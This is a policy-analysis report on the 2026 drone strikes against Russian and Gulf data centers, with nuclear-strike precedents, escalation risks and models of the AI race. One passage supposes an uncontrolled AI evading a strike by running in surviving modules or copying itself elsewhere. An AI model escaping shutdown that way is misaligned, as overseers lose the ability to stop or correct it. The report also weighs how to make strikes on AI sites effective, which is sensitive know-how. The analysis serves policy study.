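Yandex had prepared for the loss of only one data center. In regular drills, it switched off one of its six sites and moved the work to the other five. This did not prepare it for October. Roughly, if all six sites are the same size, a company can lose one without disruption as long as it normally uses no more than five-sixths of its total capacity, or 83%. To lose three, it has to leave half its capacity idle. Few companies would pay for that in peacetime, and after the third strike an industry analyst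 told the Russian news site Fontanka that Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

Amazon's zones in the UAE failed for the same reason. Both companies had planned for accidents, which rarely hit two distant buildings in the same week, but an enemy can choose to hit several. A developer that spreads its AI over a few campuses to survive an attack therefore has to consider how many it could lose at once.

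### Who felt the outages

Banks, shops, news sites and classified-ad platforms rented computers from Yandex, so they went down too. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems at Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg, at a fast-food chain, and with services people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some Yandex Pay users could not reach their savings, and one complained of having no money for food. Yandex said the money was safe but could not say when people could use it.

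Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Two federal information systems, one for veterinary oversight and one for tracking pesticides, went into emergency mode, though the agency responsible for them blamed a power cut in the Vladimir region. Users also reported trouble in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Armenia, Belarus and Serbia.

Bombing an AI site could cause similar harms, because the building may also run other services. According to Martin, two of the three Yandex sites handled both AI and everyday cloud services. An attacker targeting only the AI would still have cut off the taxis and the blood-sugar monitors. Striking a campus built only for training would do less of this harm, but many of the largest AI sites also serve models to the public, and hospitals and banks increasingly depend on those models.

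One supposed benefit of the strikes is doubtful. Cybersecurity experts said Russian bot traffic fell to 49% of its usual level afterward, and President Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media as a result. Others soon disputed this.

### How the services came back

Yandex restored its services much faster than its buildings. By October 12, search, maps, taxis and email were gradually returning with some functions missing, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Yandex arranged for three rivals to take in its cloud customers. One was VK Cloud, part of the company that owns VKontakte. A week later, Ukraine hit VKontakte's St. Petersburg data center. Moving to another provider in the same country does not help much if the enemy is attacking the whole industry. Russia's digital sovereignty rules made this worse by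 requiring companies to store data at home, while Ukraine had been free to send its data abroad.

By late October, users could reach 96% of the data on Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service. Yandex said it was spreading the load over independent sites owned by others and returning files gradually, according to Moskva News Agency's *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*. The figure had reached 99.99% by December 2, according to the company's account of its recovery in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Yandex took more than seven weeks to give people back nearly all their files, although most of its services had become usable long before.

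Business customers did less well. On November 10, Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and could not restore the remaining 2.84%. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that this could amount to about 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed the loss on severe equipment damage and on customers who had no backups on its platform, and said that those who used its backup tools lost nothing.

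To erase an AI model, an attacker would have to reach every copy, and hackers may be better at that than drones. Murphy mentions that in 2024 Ukrainian hackers wiped the data in a data center linked to the Russian military without damaging the building.

The hardware will take longer to replace. A source in the Russian technology industry told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of new equipment could take up to six months, until April 2027. Others in the industry thought it nearly impossible to get a significant volume of servers before the end of 2026. It is too early to know whether these forecasts are right. Yandex ran its taxi and email services on other machines, so their quick return does not contradict the forecasts.

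Yandex withdrew its annual revenue forecast in late October. On the day of the third strike, it had changed its user agreement to treat drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it accepts no liability, so its customers will bear much of the cost. Other Russian operators have begun buying anti-drone equipment for their sites, and people in the industry expect them to raise prices to cover the expense.

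Nearly all the numbers on the recovery come from Yandex. Outsiders can roughly check some of them, since millions of users would notice if their email was down or their photographs were missing. They can't check the 2.84% figure, but it is probably close to the truth, because it is embarrassing for a cloud company to publish and customers who had lost more would have reason to say so.

### The fate of the supercomputers

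The most important machines in these buildings for the debate about AI were three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Chervonenkis entered the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers in 19th place in 2021.

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reprinted an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant. The four specialists T-invariant interviewed were all convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. The sites used outside air for cooling, so soot could have entered the machines, caused short circuits and corroded the metal even if no flames reached them. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. The article warned that Russia might fall behind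 Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

On October 26, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them. According to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), the company said it was setting them up at new computing sites, where they would continue training language models. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three do not depend on one another, so they can be in different places.

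Yandex is the only source for the claim that the supercomputers are undamaged, and users can't check it the way they can check whether the company's email works. Yandex also had an obvious reason to reassure its investors. But the specialists had not seen the machines and were reasoning from the design of the cooling system. They acknowledged that much depended on the condition of the air filters. Yandex's decision to move the supercomputers is mild evidence for its claim, because there would be little point in reinstalling wrecked machines.

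Even if Yandex is right, it lost computing time to the strikes. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that Yandex described what the machines would do "once brought back online", so they were still off on October 26, 18 days after the first attack. There appears to be no public confirmation since then that they are running again. The delay is at least two and a half weeks and may be more than two months. That is far shorter than the years some expected, and would hardly satisfy a rival that hoped to put a competitor out of a race.

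Millions of people lost services and some businesses lost their data for good, but the chips that train the models apparently survived. Someone trying to stop an AI project would want nearly the opposite result.

Moving the chips also makes them harder to find. Chervonenkis was widely known to be at Sasovo, but Yandex's statement did not say where it went. A coalition that bombed a rogue data center without destroying the chips could face the same problem. The chips could be moved from one large building that the coalition could watch by satellite to several smaller ones that it might never find, and any inspectors it had been negotiating to send would not know where to go. Before a strike, the coalition would need some idea of how to deal with surviving hardware.

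### Was Ukraine trying to stop Russian AI?

Ukraine says it struck Yandex data centers in response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places the strikes in a broader campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on. Ukraine had already attacked oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses, and data centers were a new kind of target.

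The Reuters article *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, published by KSL, suggests a further aim, describing the strikes as "appearing to target" Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. Ukraine hit sites belonging to Yandex and Sberbank, the country's two leading AI developers, within a week. These targets fit an attack on AI or on the economy equally well, since the companies also handle a large share of Russia's payments, deliveries and cloud services. The strike on VKontakte's data center fits the economic explanation better.

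The Balakovo strike comes closest of all to a preventive strike on an AI project. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in 2024 that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer, which Sberbank plans to start using in 2027. Martin describes the data center as still under construction. If Ukraine wanted to stop the supercomputer from ever running, it attacked at the stage when Yudkowsky's coalition would be most likely to attack a rogue site. It is too early to say whether the strike will delay the opening.

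Sberbank confirmed the attack but said that all its services were running normally. Some Russian commentators took this as proof that the state-controlled bank had protected its sites better than Yandex had, but it is weak evidence if the data center was unfinished, because it may not have been running any services yet. The data center is close to a nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. Neither that plant nor a nearby hydroelectric plant reported damage. AI companies elsewhere are also looking to nuclear power, so an attacker would have to consider the risk of a stray missile hitting a nuclear plant.

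Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, given the university estimate that Russia is already as much as three to five years behind. Sberbank, however, estimates that Russian models trail by no more than nine months, according to Reuters. The bank has an interest in making its models look competitive. Its chief executive said in September that difficulty buying modern chips was the biggest reason for Russia's lag. Both estimates could be partly right if Russian companies can imitate foreign models quickly but could not have built them first.

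He nevertheless thinks the strikes will set Russian AI back further, because the Nvidia A100 chips in Yandex's supercomputers are hard to replace. He wrote this on October 16, before Yandex said the machines were intact. If they are, his argument applies only to the lost computing time and whatever other hardware burned.

### How far the lessons extend

The Yandex sites were tiny by the standards of the leading AI companies. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* gives the capacity of a new data center in the Vladimir region as just over 40 megawatts, about a twenty-fifth of the power that Amazon's site in Indiana supplies to its computers. The gap in AI chips is much wider. The three supercomputers have a combined speed of 50.36 petaflops, or about 50,000 trillion operations per second, in the high-precision arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use. An A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion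 such operations per second, so the machines must contain at least

50,360 ÷ 19.5 ≈ 2,600 chips,

and more likely 3,000 to 4,000, because no supercomputer runs at its theoretical maximum. An A100 does roughly a third of the AI work of an H100. Together the three are therefore worth somewhere around 1,000 H100s, while xAI's Colossus 2 is worth about 1.1 million.

A site much larger than Sasovo could be either harder or easier to stop. A gigawatt campus has many buildings, and a few drones that could shut down Sasovo might idle only one or two of them. But a larger site's chips would also be harder to move. Yandex could find room elsewhere for a few thousand chips, while a company that lost power and cooling for a million would probably find no empty site able to run them all, so it would have to wait for repairs or spread them across many smaller sites.

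The Russian cases are more relevant to enforcing a ban that has already taken effect. By then the giant campuses would have closed or accepted inspectors, and a rule-breaker might well have only a few thousand chips. Yandex's three machines together are about 60 times as large as the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, so they would count as a serious violation. If a company can move such a cluster within about two weeks of an attack, the coalition would have to strike accurately enough to destroy the chips or be ready to strike again.

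Both attackers were also already at war. The rule for when a strike is worthwhile counts expected retaliation as a reason not to strike, but Iran and Ukraine were already suffering most of what retaliation would bring. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran, and Russia had been attacking Ukraine's cities and power grid for more than four years. Striking data centers made little difference to how much more retaliation either country could expect. A Chinese strike on a data center in Texas during peacetime would be an entirely different decision, and the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether China's leaders would order one.

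The strikes show that drones can get through, but not how often such attacks succeed or how many drones an attacker would need. Drones that defenders shoot down rarely make the news, and Murphy notes that the UAE intercepted the vast majority of what Iran launched. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones and hit two data centers. Its success rate could be very low or very high, depending on how many it aimed at data centers, and nobody outside Iran knows that number.

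Iran and Ukraine gained from every hour of disruption, so partial success was enough for them, but it would not be enough to stop an AI that humans no longer controlled. At Kaluga, which T-invariant describes as Yandex's largest data center, drones disabled several modules and left the rest standing. An AI running there could have kept running in the surviving modules, or copied itself elsewhere in the two days before the drones reached Vladimir.

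The attackers in 2026 also did not need to know much about the computers they were hitting. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings it struck. That hardly mattered if Iran's aim was to frighten investors, since striking any well-known American company would serve that purpose. A government trying to stop one particular training run would need much better intelligence.

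## What preventive strikes on nuclear programs achieved

Iran and Ukraine struck data centers to hurt enemies they were already fighting. The closest evidence on whether force can hold back a technology comes from attacks on nuclear programs, where the attacker hoped that destroying an expensive facility would keep a rival from building something dangerous.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Most countries that enrich uranium now use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the isotope a bomb uses. An attack that stops a state from making one of these materials may push it toward the other.

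### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the research reactor known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant that damaged the reactor cores before delivery. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started running. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned the attack.

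Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the Osirak strike delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, thought a shorter delay was enough because it lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept Saddam from getting a bomb. Yudkowsky relies on a similar account when he cites Osirak as a precedent.

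The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes that Israel's strike on Iraq's Osiraq reactor was a success. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, he points out that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so producing enough for one would have taken about five years by the CIA's estimate and under eight months by Israel's. Governments could easily disagree as widely about how close a rival is to superintelligence.

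All these estimates assume nobody would have stopped Iraq. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods and a lot of extra French fuel. Reiter thinks France would have noticed and cut off the supply. Critics answered that Iraq could have kept inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980, though some French technicians stayed on site during that time.

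After the strike, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

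*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the strike on Osirak triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was almost able to build a bomb. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes Braut-Hegghammer's view of the program before the strike as "basically drifting".

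However, the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, a disputed witness, wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. If that is true, Israel bombed a program that was already meant to produce one. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences.

The researcher Jeremy Tamsett argues that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb because losing the reactor forced Iraq into uranium enrichment, which had still not produced a weapon by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was getting close. By August 1990 it had a working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

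Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor probably delayed an Iraqi bomb if Saddam would have launched a large secret program anyway, and probably hastened it if he would have let the existing program drift. Historians can't settle which he would have done. The strike clearly did not end the danger, because Saddam might well have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait and brought on the Gulf War.

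### Al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, again aiming to destroy it before it could produce plutonium. The strike badly damaged the building, and Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to rebuild it.

Israel's strike on Syria's nuclear plant is the clearest success of the four cases. Syria had only one such plant and depended on a foreign supplier, so it could not easily start again. Few governments condemned the attack. Israel did not admit to it until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating. Syria's civil war began in 2011, and the Islamic State later held much of the surrounding province. Without the strike, the group might have captured the plant, which would have been worse than a Syrian bomb.

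*Restoring IAEA Inspections in Iran* (2025) reports that, even after this strike, the IAEA was still trying to resolve questions about Syria's past nuclear activities and was preparing to visit Dair Alzour, the area where the reactor had stood.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow Iran's uranium enrichment without starting a war. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz plant until some failed, while showing the operators normal readings.

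Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. American officials reportedly believed the Stuxnet operation had delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear agreement then cut that number by about two-thirds, a far larger reduction than the Stuxnet worm had caused.

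Stuxnet did physical damage without killing anyone or leading to war, which is encouraging for those who hope that states could stop a rival's AI project without missiles. But it also supports Barnett and Scher's warning that each method of attack works only once, because engineers everywhere could study the worm after researchers published their analysis.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Their stated aim was to prevent Iran from being able to build a nuclear weapon. Israel also assassinated more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that Israel had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant deep underground at Fordow, so the United States bombed it.

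Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security that the June 2025 strikes disabled every centrifuge installed at Iran's three enrichment sites.

The delay was much less impressive. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies thought Iran could have built a bomb in three to six months before the strikes, and in about nine months to a year afterward. By those estimates, the strikes added between three and nine months. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that an early American assessment had put the setback at only "a few months", which the White House called "flat-out wrong".

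These figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, but do not predict when it would decide. US intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped its work on warheads in 2003, so its continued lack of a known bomb is weak evidence that the strikes prevented one.

The strikes did heavy damage but delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly, largely because its enriched uranium probably survived. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Going from 60% to the 90% typical of weapons is a short technical step. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan but has not been able to check. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, thinks the uranium is probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

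The strikes also made the program harder to monitor. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, 17 months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

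The attackers know less about Iran's nuclear program than they did before they bombed it. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in 2025, according to an IAEA (2025) statement to its board, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency replies that this blames the victim for a disruption the attackers caused, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026).

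On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, and President Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its program. The Arms Control Association found no evidence of nuclear activity that posed an imminent threat to the United States.

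After two months of this second war, the American estimate was still nine months to a year. Slattery and colleagues attribute this partly to American forces concentrating on conventional military targets. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute for Science and International Security found little new damage to enrichment plants but many strikes on sites for turning uranium into a weapon. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the institute considers these strikes a major setback to Iran's ability to build a bomb. Albright thinks the killing of scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The official estimate may therefore understate the delay.

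There is also some evidence that the strikes have discouraged rebuilding. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any damaged site since June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The threat of further bombing could explain this, but Iran may instead have moved the work to places that inspectors and satellites can't see. The first campaign did not satisfy the attackers, who went back to war within nine months. Iran responded by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies.

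### The larger record

Two statistical studies compare these strikes with many others. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. It found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the target country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

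The estimated effect of past fighting was almost three times its standard error. In 2020, other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on their data and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but not the explanation for the effect.

In their second study, they examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. They found that peacetime strikes delayed nuclear programs only modestly. Wartime strikes were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but left others untouched because it did not know about them.

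The peacetime result is less solid than the number 16 suggests. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, at Osirak and al-Kibar. States also tend to strike when they expect to succeed, so even a larger sample would probably overstate how well force works against a typical target.

Strikes worked best when the target country was still far from building a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law. The same would be true of AI. Destroying a half-built data center would be more effective than destroying one after a dangerous model has been trained there and copied elsewhere, but there would also be much less evidence that the half-built one was a threat.

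In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that anyone would attack Iran, partly because they expected an attack to fail. Iran was later attacked. They correctly warned that Iran had spread out its program and might have facilities the attackers didn't know about, but they also expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly, which it has not visibly done.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a strike's effect depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country just starting out may find it too expensive to begin again, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, has invested more, and may decide it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis. It fits Syria well, but it is too early to know whether it fits Iran.

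### Strikes that never happened

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program. His options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. The United States did not attack, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969, during a border crisis, the Soviet Union also seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities but did not attack.

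During the 1994 North Korean crisis, Defense Secretary William Perry was prepared to risk war, but General Gary Luck warned that North Korea would respond to an Osirak-style raid by invading the South. The United States and North Korea instead reached a deal that lasted several years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb al-Kibar. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy but declined because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification.

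These cases seem to conflict with the finding that the expected consequences of an attack hardly matter, possibly because the 2010 study counted serious plans as well as attacks. A government may plan an attack because it fears a rival's bomb, then hold back because it fears the consequences. When the target is a nuclear-armed rival's data center, the decision whether to carry out the plan is the important one.

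China, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons, and none of them has used one in war. The decision not to attack their programs looks wise in hindsight because other countries could still deter them afterward. This record may reassure someone who expects that superintelligence could also be deterred once it exists, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody would survive to deter it.

### From reactors to data centers

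An AI data center is in some ways an easier target than a nuclear program. The largest AI sites are above ground and easy to find, whereas Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain.

The supply of AI chips also depends on a few companies, above all the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If these companies refused to replace what a strike destroyed, a data center's owner might be unable to rebuild, much as Iraq could not replace Osirak after France declined to help. This would work only against a country that the suppliers were willing to cut off.

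A short delay may also matter more in AI. Six months made little difference to Iraq's decade-long nuclear effort, but at the recent pace, the computing power of the largest data center grows about 1.8-fold in that time. A six-month delay might therefore be enough for a rival that only wants to stay ahead, but a coalition enforcing a ban would need to use the time to achieve something more lasting.

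Other differences make a strike less effective. Iran had to hide its uranium to save it, while an AI developer can copy its model weights in minutes. Iraq and Syria each had one critical facility, but a large AI company may have a dozen sites and can rent others. A developer can replace destroyed chips without the smuggling and secret factories that slowed Iraq, because chips are ordinary commercial goods.

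Civilian use also complicates strikes on data centers. Attackers faced this ambiguity at Osirak, which was officially a civilian reactor, but few Iraqis would have noticed its loss. Millions of people may depend on a large AI site, which makes a strike more harmful and gives the owner a strong commercial reason to rebuild that Syria did not have with al-Kibar.

The most important difference is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, while none of the countries targeted in the four cases did. The closest exception outside these cases came during the Gulf War in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site and missed by a wide margin. A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centers would therefore be much less like the Osirak strike than like the attacks on China that Washington and Moscow considered and abandoned.

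The successful strikes are a better guide to enforcing a ban against a small country with one large site and imported chips. That country would resemble Syria in 2007, provided it hadn't already trained and copied a dangerous model. If it resembled Iraq in 1981 instead, it would start again in secret with more people and money. Saddam's program ended only after he lost a war and inspectors could find and dismantle what the bombs had missed. A coalition that destroyed a data center might also need inspectors to account for the remaining chips, and the strike could make the country much less willing to let them in.

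## How a strike could escalate into a wider war

China and the United States could both answer an attack on a data center with nuclear weapons. No state has bombed a nuclear power in peacetime to stop it from developing a technology, so analysts have to rely on formal models, wargames and their own judgment to study how such a conflict might escalate.

### Routes from one strike to a war

The victim might destroy one of the attacker's data centers in return. If both governments considered this a fair exchange, the fighting could end there, but they might not agree on what is fair. Suppose China destroyed Colossus 2. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so the United States would have to hit about 14 sites of that size to destroy as much computing power. Americans might think this was fair, while Chinese leaders would see 14 attacks in response to one.

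If the attacker has few data centers to lose, the victim is more likely to hit something else, such as power plants or military bases. The conflict could also spread to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A country that had just lost a million chips would also have a new reason to care who controls the factories that could replace them.

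A limited strike can look like the start of a full-scale attack. Radar may show approaching missiles, but not how many more will follow, and some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the attacker also disabled air defenses, the victim would see less of what was coming while deciding how to respond. Automation could leave less time for that decision. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which a conflict escalates at the speed of machines.

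The strike might also seem to threaten the victim's nuclear forces. Armed forces use commercial cloud services, and the American military uses Amazon's. There is no public evidence that any country runs its nuclear command systems in the same buildings as its leading AI projects, but an attacker could not be sure what else depended on a site. If military networks failed after the strike, the victim might reasonably wonder whether the attacker had intended that.

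The AI itself could cause similar fears. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI might help a state find its enemy's submarines and missiles, and that even the impression of this ability could push nuclear powers toward hair-trigger alert. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a nuclear power falling behind might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

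Defensive measures can also create pressure to attack early. In the earlier example, a strike was worthwhile when it had a 0.5 chance of averting the loss, but not once backups and spare sites had cut that chance to 0.1. If a rival's site is exposed today but the rival will finish dispersing its chips next year, a government that would never attack the finished network might attack while the rival is still building it. This is a problem for Mazarr's resilience plan, which makes the world safer only after the work is complete.

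### RAND's work on preventive attack

The most direct study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They looked at four things that affect whether a state attacks to stop a rival's rise:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power its leaders expect;
- how well the various forms of preventive action would work;
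- how much those actions would cost;
- whether the leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

Leaders are most tempted to attack when they expect a large shift that will leave them vulnerable to a hostile rival, and think preventing it by force is worth the likely harm. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes a version of the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

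Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why it might be low: politicians have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, a strike might not end the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AIs were plainly improving themselves rapidly.

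In their RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI knows what it can do, while a state without it has only forecasts. The leader may also have better weapons and defenses by then, which would reduce the losses it would expect from an attack. If they are right, MAIM focuses on the less likely attacker, because its central case is a state that is behind and sabotages the leader.

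These estimates depend heavily on what leaders believe, so they could change quickly. Import AI points out that telling politicians how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be better, since they would then be unprepared for the other dangers.

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes wants the US government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first, by means ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on data centers. The options include preventive strikes before China has AGI, and he says planners must consider the risk of a general war. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes also wants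 the government to prepare drills. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to strike data centers over how China might use them in the future.

Stokes proposes preparing for a strike, and his report is not government policy. But military planning can make an option easier to choose in a crisis, and China's planners can also read the report. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme of published views on the likelihood of preventive war, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme. Stokes's proposal does not show that the high estimates are right, but it is some evidence that people in the American defense community would take such a strike seriously.

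### Models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest version of the model, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it.

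This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use to describe the choice between racing to AGI and holding back. They begin with the payoffs as supporters of a race would see them. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both race and get 2, though both would have preferred 3.

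Root then makes his model more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is especially discouraging, because in many games players cooperate once they know they will meet again. Conditions for cooperation can emerge when Root adds risks that both countries share, such as AI escaping control or spreading to terrorists, and lets those risks accumulate.

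Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a similar result by changing the payoffs. They lower the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that winning would bring complete dominance. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether or not it races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

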